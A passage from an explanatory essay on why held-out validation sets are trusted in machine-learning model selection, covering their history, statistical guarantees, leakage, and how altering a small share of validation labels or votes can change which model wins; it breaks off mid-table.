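# Held-out validation sets in model selection: why they are trusted and how adversarial access breaks that trust

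## What held-out data is for and how the practice arose

In machine learning, held-out data are examples that a model's builders keep out of its training so that they can later test it on data that did not influence it. They use the results to choose among models and to estimate how often the chosen one will make mistakes in use. Suppose a team must choose between two spam filters, A and B. It trains both on the same 10,000 emails, which people have labelled as spam or legitimate. After training, filter A mislabels 20 of those emails and filter B mislabels 300.

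The team can't tell from those counts which filter is better. Training adjusts a filter to match the labels on its training emails, and it can do so by picking up patterns that will also hold in future mail or accidents of these particular 10,000 messages. A program that stored every training email with its label and passed everything else as legitimate would make no training errors, but it would stop no spam that it hadn't stored. Filter A may be the better filter, or it may just have memorized more of the training emails. To find out, the team needs labelled emails that weren't used to train either filter.

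Suppose the team set aside another 4,000 labelled emails before it began. The learning procedure fits each model's parameters (its numerical weights) to the original 10,000 emails, the *training set*. The team uses half of the reserved emails, the *validation set*, to compare candidate models and choose one. After choosing, it uses the other half, the *test set*, once to estimate the chosen model's error. Usage varies, and older work often uses "test" for both halves.

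The team cares about the *true error*, the probability R(f) = P[f(x) ≠ y] that filter f mislabels a fresh email x, whose correct label is y, from the mail it will handle. Nobody can compute the true error because that mail has not yet arrived, so the team estimates it with the *validation error*, the fraction of validation emails that f mislabels. Probability theory bounds the gap between the two, under assumptions about how the team drew the emails and picked the candidate filters.

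To select a model, the team first lists the *hyperparameters*, the settings it must fix before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers in a neural network. It trains one candidate for each combination of settings it wants to try, scores every candidate on the validation set, and keeps the one with the lowest error. If A mislabels 100 of the 2,000 validation emails (5%) and B mislabels 80 (4%), the team keeps B, even though B did worse in training. It then runs B on the test set, finds perhaps 86 errors, and reports 4.3%.

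The last step is needed even though B already has a score on unseen emails, because the team picked B for its low score, and a low score is partly luck. If twenty filters all had a true error rate of 4% and made their mistakes independently, each would mislabel about 80 validation emails on average, but the luckiest would typically mislabel about 64 and appear to have an error rate of 3.2%. The test set played no part in the choice, so B's score on it doesn't have this bias.

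Two variants are common. In *k-fold cross-validation*, the team splits its data into k equal parts and trains k times, each time leaving out a different part and scoring on it, then averages the k scores. This suits small data sets because every example serves for both training and validation, but it takes k times the computation. In *early stopping*, the candidates are successive states of one network during a single training run. The team scores the network on the validation set at intervals and keeps the state with the lowest error. If it checks a hundred times, it is selecting among a hundred candidates, though practitioners seldom describe it that way.

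### From shrinkage to cross-validation

The problem is older than machine learning. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traced it to educational statistics. In 1931 Larson split a sample at random, fitted a regression (a formula that predicts an outcome from several measurements) to one part, and tested it on the other. The correlation between prediction and outcome was lower in the second part, an effect known as *shrinkage*. In the same year Wherry proposed the adjusted multiple correlation coefficient, a formula that corrects for shrinkage without held-out data. But in 1941 Horst found, in a study of predictions of success in marriage, that the drop between the original sample and a check sample depended strongly on how the researcher had constructed the predictor, which is a reason to measure the drop directly rather than rely on a formula.

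Engineers who built machines to read handwriting had reached a similar routine by the early 1960s. In *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, Highleyman (1962) described a feasibility study as designing the machine, often from one set of sample patterns, and then testing it on a different set. Experimenters commonly took the share of test patterns that the machine got wrong as its error probability. Highleyman examined how accurate that estimate was and how it improved with more samples, worked out confidence intervals, and applied them to published results. Highleyman also concluded that an experimenter with a fixed number of samples should never use a smaller share for testing than for design. Later practice went the other way. For example, according to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the most common version of MNIST, a collection of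 handwritten digits that was a standard benchmark for years, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

Highleyman also contributed data. He and Kamentsky, a colleague at Bell Labs, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, which gave 1,800 characters on punch cards. He later offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. Orr and Kang (2024) recount in *AI as a Sport* that Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method of recognising hand-printed characters, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky duplicated the method on their own cards, it reached 19.6%. The two figures come from different handwriting, so the drop reflects both shrinkage and a change of material, but it still showed how unreliable a self-reported score could be. Bledsoe then trained on the characters of 40 writers and tested on those of the remaining ten. Orr and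 Kang call this probably the first documented train-test split. That can be true at most for machine learning, since Larson's experiment came thirty years earlier. Even there, Highleyman described testing on a different sample as the popular procedure, which suggests that others were doing something similar.

The statisticians, meanwhile, wanted to avoid giving up so much data. Mosteller and Tukey set out the extreme case in 1968: set aside a single case, fit to the rest, test on the case left out, and repeat for every case. Stone credited them with the first clear general statement of the method and then changed its purpose. Earlier authors had mostly used held-out cases to assess a predictor they already had. Stone used them to choose one. For a sample S of n cases and a setting α, he computed

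C(α) = (1/n) Σᵢ L[yᵢ, ŷ(xᵢ; α, S₋ᵢ)],

where ŷ(xᵢ; α, S₋ᵢ) is the prediction for case i from a model fitted without case i, and L is a loss, a measure of how far the prediction falls from the true value yᵢ. The chosen α is the one that makes C(α) smallest. In one example α fixed how far to pull each of 14 baseball players' batting averages, taken over 45 turns at bat, towards the average of the group. The method chose 0.877, so a player's own record counted for only about an eighth of the prediction. In today's terms α is a hyperparameter and Stone was doing model selection.

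He also saw that the value of C(α) at the chosen α could not also serve as an estimate of the chosen predictor's error. To assess the choice, he removed one case, ran the entire selection on the remaining n − 1 (leaving out each of those in turn), and predicted the removed case. He repeated this for all n cases. This "two-deep" analysis serves the purpose of a separate test set. Stone acknowledged that the belief that choosing this way is better than choosing by fit "can at present only be supported by numerical examples". He disliked the word "validation" for its "ring of excessive confidence" and preferred "assessment".

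### The referee

Stone's cautious statistician sets aside part of the sample "without looking at it". That works for someone who wants to know the answer, but it offers less to a funder who reads other people's scores. By the 1970s, American funders had grown distrustful of artificial intelligence research. Orr and Kang describe how funding returned in 1986, when Charles Wayne, a manager at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tied it to shared tasks, numerical measures of success and a neutral evaluator, the National Bureau of Standards, which was soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

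This arrangement became known as the *common task framework*. Donoho (2017), in *50 Years of Data Science*, lists its three ingredients: a public training set, enrolled competitors who each build a prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs the submitted rules on test data hidden from the competitors and reports the scores. Donoho considers the framework the neglected reason for machine learning's success.

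The first DARPA speech-recognition test fell well short of that description. Pallett (1987), who organised the test for the bureau, set out the rules in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. About half of the recorded sentences were for training and the rest for testing. The bureau picked 100 test sentences for systems adapted to a known speaker and another 100 for systems meant to work with any speaker. It sent them in the last week of February to the two participants, the research company BBN and Carnegie Mellon University. Each laboratory ran its own system and could use its own scoring software. So the data stayed secret only until a few weeks before the meeting, and after that the validity of the results depended on the laboratories following the rules.

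The organisers tightened the procedure over the next two years. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, reports that the bureau had written a standard scoring program and was holding back some of the recordings for future rounds. Researchers had also noticed that eight of the twelve speakers in the new test appeared elsewhere in the recordings, so they agreed on a training set of 72 speakers that excluded those eight. The next year's round again used fresh sentences, according to *October 1989 Benchmark Tests* from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes the recordings. BBN and Carnegie Mellon submitted their systems' transcripts to NIST for that round.

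Researchers had complained about this testing, but according to Orr and Kang, they were soon scoring their own systems every hour on data they had set aside, and improving them in small steps. Testing had begun as a check by an outsider and became the ordinary way to decide what to try next. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarizes the field's resulting rule as "Anything goes on the training set."

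### Query, read and write access

That freedom is safe only while the people who build the candidate models have no access to the held-out data. People can gain access in three ways, and the speech tests of the 1980s include an early, innocent example of each.

*Query access* is the ability to submit models or predictions and see their scores without seeing the data. Suppose the spam team runs an internal page that returns the validation error of any filter an engineer uploads. One engineer uploads 400 variants overnight and keeps the best. She has not read a single validation email, but she learned a little about the emails from each score, and her final filter reflects what she learned. Pallett's 1987 rules forbade laboratories to optimise their systems by repeatedly analysing and re-using the test sentences. The rules made exceptions for demonstrating the effect of different grammars,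 algorithms and system designs, and Pallett admitted that such extensive use "constitutes training on test material". Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that a textbook by Duda and Hart had warned of "training on the testing data" in 1973.

*Read access* is the ability to see held-out examples or their labels. An engineer who opens the validation folder to trace a bug may notice that forty of the legitimate emails come from one bank and add a rule that lets that bank's mail through. The validation error then drops by more than the true error does. In the 1987 tests, the organisers drew the test sentences from a fixed list that BBN had composed for the task, and both laboratories had the whole list. Some of the grammars, which a recogniser uses to predict word sequences, had therefore been fitted to text that included the test. Pallett asked the laboratories to document any such use. Publishing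 a benchmark's test set, which Hardt observes machine-learning practitioners routinely did, gives everyone read access.

*Write access* is the ability to change the held-out examples, their labels, which examples belong to which set, the *scorer* (the code and machine that compute and report a score), or the reported score itself. An engineer on the spam team who relabels promotional newsletters as spam after a manager complains is using write access, and may change which filter wins. A programmer whose scoring script skips every email on which filter A crashes is using it too. Someone can have write access without read access. If the team builds its validation set from messages that customers report as spam, every customer can add to the set without being able to see it, and some customers may be spammers.

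The speech programme had its own case in October 1987, when the bureau chose 10 of the 25 test sentences for four of the speakers from those on which BBN's system had made errors in March. It hoped this would make progress easier to show. Pallett later acknowledged that the choice made the overall scores somewhat lower than random selection would have. A test set chosen partly from one system's past errors would also bias comparisons against that system, because it need not include the sentences on which a rival system does worst.

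The scores in these examples were distorted even though nobody meant to cheat. A validation error is informative about the true error because the candidates and the validation emails have not influenced each other, and an engineer can end that separation even when trying to help. Intent does affect how distorted the scores become, because an engineer who corrects labels in good faith will sometimes favour A and sometimes B, while someone who wants A to win can find the emails on which the two filters disagree and change only those.

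## What a clean validation set guarantees, and on what assumptions

If nobody on the spam team has read the validation emails, changed them or interfered with the scorer, the team can work out how far a candidate's validation error is likely to be from its true error. It can also work out how much it risks by keeping the candidate with the lowest validation error. The argument has two steps and works for any kind of model.

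### One model

Suppose a team has finished training a single filter f and scores it on n validation emails drawn independently from the mail it will handle. On each email the filter is right (a loss of 0) or wrong (a loss of 1), and it is wrong with probability R(f). Scoring the filter is therefore like flipping a biased coin n times to estimate its bias. The validation error R̂(f) equals R(f) on average, but it will be somewhat off on any particular set of emails.

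Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how often it will be far off. For any margin t,

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the standard proof. Let D be the sum, over the n emails, of the loss minus R(f). The validation error overshoots by at least t when D ≥ nt, or equivalently when exp(λD) ≥ exp(λnt) for any positive λ. A non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, so the probability of overshooting is at most the mean of exp(λD) divided by exp(λnt). Because the emails are independent, the mean of exp(λD) is a product of n separate means, one per email, each at most exp(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnt), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Undershooting has the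 same bound, so the two-sided bound has a factor of 2. Without independence, the proof fails at the product step, and the average loss may never settle near R(f).

With 10,000 validation emails and a 5% chance of failure, the margin t is 1.4 percentage points. A filter with a validation error of 4% therefore has a true error between 2.6% and 5.4%, unless the team drew an unrepresentative validation set, which happens at most one time in twenty. The margin is wide because the inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50%. For error rates around 4%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.4 points.

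The team can't apply the same inequality to the training emails. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that a rule for a fixed classifier does not automatically hold when the same sample is used both to fit and to evaluate it. A guarantee from training data has to cover every filter that training could have produced, which makes the margin much wider. For linear classifiers, the paper uses a standard formula that depends on the number of features. With 100 features and 10,000 training emails, it allows for a gap of about 72 points, which is too large to be useful. The margin from held-out data is 1.4 points whether the filter has a hundred parameters or a billion, because its formula doesn't include the number of parameters. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows why. It fixes an arbitrary classifier, applies Hoeffding's inequality to it, and only then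 substitutes the network learned from the separate training set.

### Many candidates

Now suppose the team has k candidates. (Here k counts candidates, not the folds of cross-validation.) Each has a chance of at most 2 exp(−2nt²) of getting a validation error that is off by t or more. The *union bound* says that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any candidate's score is off by t or more is at most 2k exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ, the failure probability the team will accept, and solving for t gives

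t = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k validation errors lie within t of the true errors at once. Let f̂ be the candidate with the lowest validation error and f* the one with the lowest true error. Then

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + t ≤ R̂(f*) + t ≤ R(f*) + 2t.

The outer inequalities use the margin t, and the middle one holds because f̂ had the lowest score. The candidate that the team keeps is therefore at most 2t worse than the best one it trained. These are the values of t for δ = 0.05, in percentage points:

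| Validation examples | 1 candidate | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With 10,000 emails and 100 candidates, t is about 2.0 points, and the chosen filter is at most about 4.1 points worse than the best. If the team trains 10,000 candidates instead, t rises only to about 2.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty for searching depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, not the number itself. This is the main reason people trust the practice. A team can try a hundred times as many ideas and add only half a point of uncertainty, so it has little reason to limit them. Reducing t is much harder, since halving it takes four times as many emails.

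The union bound holds even when the candidates' mistakes aren't independent, which matters because filters trained on the same emails tend to fail on the same messages. *Ensemble Validation* (2016) states the result for classifiers whose validation examples may be the same, partly overlapping or separate. The bound is pessimistic for similar candidates, because a hundred filters that disagree on only a handful of emails are much less likely to include one with a misleadingly good score than a hundred unrelated filters.

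It is also pessimistic when some candidate is very good. A filter with a true error above ε gets all n emails right with probability at most exp(−εn), so with probability at least 1 − δ, a winner that makes no mistakes has a true error below ln(k/δ)/n. For 10,000 emails and 100 candidates, that is 0.08 points. A lemma in *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) gives a similar result for numerical predictions. The expected squared error of the chosen function is at most twice the best available, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of functions and is inversely proportional to the number of validation examples, rather than to its square root.

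With enough candidates, even the logarithm of their number is large. In an example from the 2025 textbook, the task is to predict from student numbers whether each student's birthday falls on an even or odd day. There are 2n students, n of them in the sample, and the candidates are all 2²ⁿ possible assignments of "even" and "odd". At least one candidate fits the sample perfectly, but it does no better than chance on the students outside the sample. They make up at least half of the total, so the candidate's expected error is at least 25%. The bound still holds, but its margin is over 80 percentage points.

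### Why the winner's score is too low

Each candidate's validation error equals its true error on average, but this is not generally true of the winner, the candidate with the lowest validation error. The winner's validation error is never higher than that of f*, which averages R(f*), and R(f*) is no higher than the winner's true error. So on average the winner looks at least as good as it is, and usually better, as the luckiest of the twenty equally good filters did.

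*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* explains the bias by imagining that one validation email is replaced with a fresh one. Any candidate trained beforehand would stay the same, but a different candidate might win, so the validation emails are not interchangeable with future mail for the winner. A test set provides emails that are interchangeable with future mail, as long as the team doesn't use it to choose. If the team is disappointed by B's test error, trains a neural network instead, and keeps the network because its test error is lower, the test set has become a second validation set, and the network's score on it is biased too.

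The finite-candidate bound covers the winner. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner's true error is within 2.0 points of its validation error. But an untouched test set of the same size narrows the margin to 1.4 points and removes the bias.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured this optimism on thirteen small benchmark data sets. They used a kernel classifier, which labels a new example according to its similarity to the training examples, and compared two protocols for tuning its two hyperparameters. In the first, they tuned on all the data and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with the settings fixed. In the second, they repeated the tuning inside every fold without that fold's held-out examples, much as Stone had done in his two-deep analysis. The first protocol gave a lower estimated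 error on all thirteen data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. On the breast cancer data, the estimates were 26.3% and 27.5%. When Cawley and Talbot compared three learning methods on the same data sets with an unbiased protocol, the methods differed by only about 0.2 points, so a bias of this size could easily change which method appears best.

Heavy tuning can also lead to choosing a worse model. Cawley and Talbot tried a more flexible version of the classifier, with a separate scale for every feature. It includes the simpler version as a special case, so with ideal settings it could do no worse. On a heart data set with 170 training examples and 13 features, the flexible version had the better selection score, which was the total squared error from leaving out one example at a time (37.0 against 42.6), but its test error was higher (22.8% against 16.7%). In simulations with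 64 examples, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps of tuning and then began to rise, while the cross-validation score continued to improve.

With 64 validation examples and 100 candidates, t is 25 points, so the finite-candidate bound gives no protection at that scale. Cawley and Talbot found that validation sets of 256 examples led to settings much closer to the best ones, so their results are a warning mainly for people with little data or many hyperparameters.

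### Why cross-validation promises less

The proof of this guarantee doesn't cover cross-validation, which avoids permanently setting data aside for validation. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the independent losses of one fixed model. Ten-fold cross-validation averages the losses of ten different models, and the model the team deploys, which is usually trained on all the data, is not among them. The losses are also dependent, because every email is used for validation in one fold and for training in the other nine.

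Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the model in hand. It is better understood as an estimate of the same procedure's average error across many training sets of that size. This may suit a researcher comparing learning methods, but it is less useful to someone about to deploy one particular model. They also simulated a classification problem with 90 examples and 1,000 features, and computed the usual 90% confidence intervals as if the losses were independent. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach that rate.

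Bengio and Grandvalet showed in 2004 that no formula can estimate the variance of k-fold cross-validation without bias for every population. Theory has since made progress under further conditions. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) derives an exact expression for the variance by separating each example's influence as a validation case from its influence as training data. To a first approximation, k-fold cross-validation has the smallest variance among schemes that train on the same share of the data, because it uses every example equally often in both roles. The paper also shows how to build confidence intervals, but these are valid only in the limit of large samples and need a consistent estimate of the variance. The 2025 textbook calls standard cross-validation a heuristic that is fairly robust in practice but has no theoretical guarantee, which is still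 a fair description of its use for choosing among candidates.

### Four assumptions

The bound for a separate validation set depends on four assumptions: the examples come from the population of interest, the team finalized the candidate models without seeing those examples, the labels are correct, and the scorer reports the results accurately.

The proof sets the average loss on a validation email equal to R(f), which requires the emails to come from the population on which R(f) is defined. If they come from somewhere else, the validation error approaches the error rate on that other mail, and collecting more of it makes the team more confident in the wrong number. To take the textbook's example, a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* may do badly on Twitter. A validation set of newspaper articles would not reveal this. The emails must also be drawn independently of one another,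 or the product step in Hoeffding's proof fails.

The proof can treat each candidate as a coin with a constant bias because the candidates were fixed in advance. Read access to the validation emails breaks this assumption, because an engineer can then fit a filter to those particular emails. The union bound also relies on this assumption, and its k must count every candidate that could have won, including those the team discarded. Somebody who tried 10,000 filters and mentions 100 should still use k = 10,000. If each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, there is no fixed list to count, and the bound needs a different argument.

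The loss is defined against correct labels, but the scorer can only compare a prediction with the recorded label, so R̂(f) estimates how often the filter disagrees with whoever did the labelling. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, filters with true errors of 4% and 5% will average 8.6% and 9.5% on the validation set, so the better one still tends to score better. But systematic mistakes can reverse the order. Suppose 2% of the mail is newsletters that customers want but the labellers marked as spam. A filter that delivers them all and has a true error of 4% will average 6% on the validation set, while one that blocks them all and has a true error of 5% will average 3%.

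The middle inequality, R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(f*), requires an honest scorer. The team compares the scores it receives, so the inequality holds only if those scores are the actual average losses on the whole validation set. The script that skips filter A's crashes breaks the inequality without altering any data.

The 2025 textbook names only two key assumptions, that the samples are drawn independently from one distribution and that future examples come from the same distribution. It also discusses at length what happens when the choice of model depends on the sample. Like mathematical treatments generally, it takes the labels and the scorer for granted, because the notation defines y as the correct label and R̂(f) as the average. The bound therefore has no term for deliberate changes to the labels or the scorer.

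### Leakage by accident

The assumptions often fail even without any such person. *Leakage* is a relationship between inputs and answers that comes from how someone collected, sampled or processed the data, and that will be absent when the model is in use. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered 20 reviews from 17 scientific fields and counted 329 affected papers. The count was 294 in the peer-reviewed version (2023), and had reached 648 papers in 30 fields on the project's Princeton University web page by May 2024.

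These totals can't give an overall rate because the list includes only reviews that found errors. The counts also depend on judgement. For one review of 62 radiology papers, the 2022 preprint listed all 62 as affected and the later web page listed 16. But most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they will have missed cases. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an essay on the same evidence, suggests the total is a vast underestimate.

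Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, and nearly all break one of two assumptions. In some, the candidates depend on the held-out data because researchers use no separate test set, fill in missing values or select features using all the data, or leave copies of the same example on both sides of the split. In others, the test set represents the wrong population. Researchers may test on data from before the training period, reuse people from the training set, or drop difficult cases, as in a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline patients. The remaining type is the use of a feature that the model shouldn't have, such as blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure. The survey lists problems with labels and scorers separately from leakage. Ten of its 20 reviews reported problems with data quality, including outcomes that were poor stand-ins for the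 thing under study, and four reported unsuitable measures of performance.

Copies of training examples in the validation set are especially harmful to model selection because they favour candidates that memorize. Suppose that a fifth of the validation emails are copies of mass mailings in the training set, but all future mailings will be new. A filter that memorizes mailings makes no mistakes on the copies and mislabels 10% of the rest, for a validation error of 8%. A filter that has learned more general patterns mislabels 9% of both kinds. Validation therefore selects the first filter, although the second would do better on future mail. A validation set ten times as large, with the same share of copies, would make this wrong choice more likely.

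Rows can also be related without being identical. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a histopathology study, criticised by Oner and colleagues in 2020, that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from images of their tissue. Different images of the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets. A model could therefore do well by recognising a patient's tissue, which would not help it predict mutations in new patients. Splitting the data by patient prevents this by keeping all of a person's images in the same set.

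Even after splitting by patient, a validation set can have far fewer independent examples than images. If 10,000 validation images came from 100 patients and each patient's images were nearly alike, the set would be little more informative than 100 independent examples, and the margin for 100 candidates would be about 20 points instead of 2. The web page lists dependence between training and test examples in all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging, 42 of 59 in a review of molecular biology, and 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging.

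Publication in a good journal doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked for leakage. According to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had been cited more than 600 times before researchers found leakage in it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran the analyses in a field where leakage had affected the choice between models. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older method. All four papers they corrected had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two others had wrongly reused a data set completed that way, and the fourth had used predictors that were proxies for civil war itself. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively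 better than logistic regression. They noted that a reader could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone.

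## How few altered validation examples change which model wins

In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked how well a program can learn if an adversary corrupts some of its examples. In his model, each example has a small probability ε of coming from the adversary instead of from nature. The adversary knows the right answer and the program's internal state, has unlimited computing power, and can supply any input with any label. Adversaries this strong are rare, but a guarantee that holds against them also covers faulty equipment, careless labellers and ordinary cheats.

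In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, in full 1993), Kearns and Li proved a limit on what any program can achieve against this adversary. To adapt their argument to spam filtering, suppose the adversary supplies a share ε of the examples, shop newsletters make up a share p of the mail, and nothing else in the data reveals whether customers want them. If customers do, honest newsletters labelled "legitimate" make up (1 − ε)p of the examples, and the adversary uses its share ε to add newsletters labelled "spam". If customers don't, the honest labels are "spam" and the adversary adds newsletters labelled "legitimate". When p = ε/(1 − ε), the data look the same in both cases, however many examples the program collects. A filter must either deliver newsletters or block them, so in one of the two cases it gets them all wrong, and its error is ε/(1 − ε), or just over 1% when ε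 is 1%.

Kearns and Li also showed that a program that picks the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements with a large enough sample will still succeed as long as ε is below a quarter of the allowed error. Picking the candidate with the lowest validation error is the same rule.

Valiant's adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples, whereas someone with write access to a validation set can read all of it before choosing which examples to change. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced this stronger adversary, which is the appropriate one for a validation set.

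### The bound after tampering

Suppose the team has fixed its k candidates and drawn n clean validation emails, and an adversary then replaces εn of the emails. Let R̃(f) be the error of filter f on the altered set. Each replacement changes the filter's count of mistakes by at most one, so R̃(f) differs from the clean validation error R̂(f) by at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, all k clean validation errors were within t of the true errors, so all the altered ones are within t + ε. If f̃ is the candidate with the lowest altered error and f* the one with the lowest true error, then

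R(f̃) ≤ R̃(f̃) + t + ε ≤ R̃(f*) + t + ε ≤ R(f*) + 2t + 2ε.

The adversary therefore adds at most 2ε to the loss the team risked with clean data. This holds even if the adversary has seen every candidate, because the step from R̂ to R̃ uses only counting and so covers every possible replacement. The probability δ is also unaffected, since it applies to the clean emails, which the team drew before the adversary acted.

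With 10,000 emails, 100 candidates and ε = 1%, the bound rises from 4.1 points to 6.1. Collecting more emails reduces 2t, but it doesn't reduce 2ε if the adversary always supplies the same share of them, as when 1% of the customers who report spam are spammers. If the adversary can change only a fixed number of emails, collecting more reduces 2ε too, so 100 altered emails among a million add 0.02 points to the bound.

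No rule for choosing a single filter can improve on 2ε in general. Blanc (2026) explains why in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, using an argument much like that of Kearns and Li. If newsletters make up a share 2ε of the mail and the adversary flips the labels on half of them, the validation set has as many newsletters labeled wanted as unwanted, whether customers really want all of them or none. A filter that treats all newsletters alike is therefore wrong about every newsletter, a share 2ε of the mail, in one of the two cases.

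A filter that tossed a coin for each newsletter would misclassify only half of them in either case. Blanc proved that randomness can help in this way quite generally, at least when some hypothesis makes no errors on clean data. It reduces the best achievable error from 2ε to ε if the adversary can change only labels, and to 1.5ε if the adversary can change whole examples. But Blanc's rules mix majority votes among several hypotheses, and choosing randomly among the original hypotheses is not always enough. The best achievable error is still 2ε for a team that has to deploy one of its candidates unchanged.

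### Fifty-one labels

The bound covers the worst case, but close contests come near it. Suppose filter A makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 validation emails and filter B makes 600. They share 400 of these mistakes, so A alone is wrong on 100 emails and B alone on 200. This is strong evidence that A is better, because if the filters were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten million trials.

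Now an adversary flips the labels of 51 emails that only B got wrong, which changes 0.51% of the data. B now counts as right on those emails and A as wrong, so B has 549 mistakes, A has 551, and the team picks B. The new error rates, 5.49% for B and 5.51% for A, don't look odd. Each has moved by about half a point, well within the 1.4-point margin for one filter on a set of this size.

Each such flip narrows the gap by two mistakes, so the adversary needs to change only slightly more than half as many labels as there are mistakes separating the models. A gap of 0.2 percentage points, like the one between Cawley and Talbot's learning methods, would be 20 mistakes on 10,000 examples, and 11 flips would reverse it.

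Random flips are far less effective. The two filters agree on 9,700 of the 10,000 emails, and flipping one of those labels changes both scores equally. An adversary flipping labels at random would have to flip about 5,000, half the set, to erase A's expected lead. To do it with 51, the adversary must know where the filters disagree, which only requires running both filters, or close copies of them, on the emails.

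A team could refuse to choose unless one filter's lead is statistically significant. After 51 flips, A alone is wrong on 151 emails and B alone on 149, so the difference would not be significant. This rule would keep the team from choosing B with confidence, but the team would also lose its good reason for choosing A. The rule gives little protection, since about 70 flips would give B a lead that is significant at the usual 5% level.

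Real test sets contain this many wrong labels without any adversary. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then had five people check each label selected for review. They confirmed 54 errors among the 10,000 small images in CIFAR-10's test set, or 0.54%. When they corrected or removed the errors in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger image collection, the models kept their relative ranks. Accidental errors don't concentrate on the examples that separate the two leading models.

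Label errors aren't random. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced the labellers' mistakes more often than smaller ones, which gives larger models an undeserved advantage on noisier data sets. On ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%.

### When one example is enough

Counting mistakes limits each email's influence, because one email can add at most one mistake to a filter's total. Many teams instead use *log loss*, which has no upper limit for a single email. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct label, measured in nats.

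Suppose A leads B by an average of 0.001 nats over 10,000 emails, or 10 nats in total. The adversary finds an email whose correct label A gives a probability of 0.999999 and B gives 0.9. Flipping that label raises A's loss from almost nothing to 13.8 nats and B's from 0.1 to 2.3. This turns A's 10-nat lead into a deficit of about 1.6 nats, so changing one label in 10,000 changes the winner. If A had given the other label a probability of exactly zero, its average loss would now be infinite. The 2ε bound requires losses between 0 and 1. It extends to losses between 0 and any finite M if both t and ε are multiplied by M, but not to unbounded losses.

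Leaderboards that rank language models by human votes have a similar weakness. Chatbot Arena shows visitors two models' answers to the same question and asks which is better. It converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two ratings determines the probability that one model beats the other. Fitting the ratings means minimising log loss on the votes, so a vote for the model expected to lose affects them strongly.

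Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. There are too many subsets to test each one, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, dropped the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to check. In a historical set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two changed the leader. In those two votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

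Other leaderboards were sturdier. On MT-bench, where expert judges compared answers to 80 carefully written questions, Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader. Their search can miss smaller sets of votes, so these numbers are upper limits on how many deletions are needed. They were testing how fragile the rankings are and did not assume an attacker, but anyone able to delete two chosen votes could have changed the leader of a more fragile leaderboard.

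### What someone with write access can change

Write access may cover more than labels. The table lists six things it may cover, along with the assumption that changing each one breaks and whether the 2t + 2ε bound still holds.

| What someone changes | Assumption it breaks | Does the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The labels are correct | Yes, if ε is the share of labels changed |
| Inputs | The examples come from the population of interest | Yes, if ε is the share of inputs changed |
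| Choice of rows | The examples are independent draws from that population | Yes for adding or removing a share ε, no for choosing the whole set |
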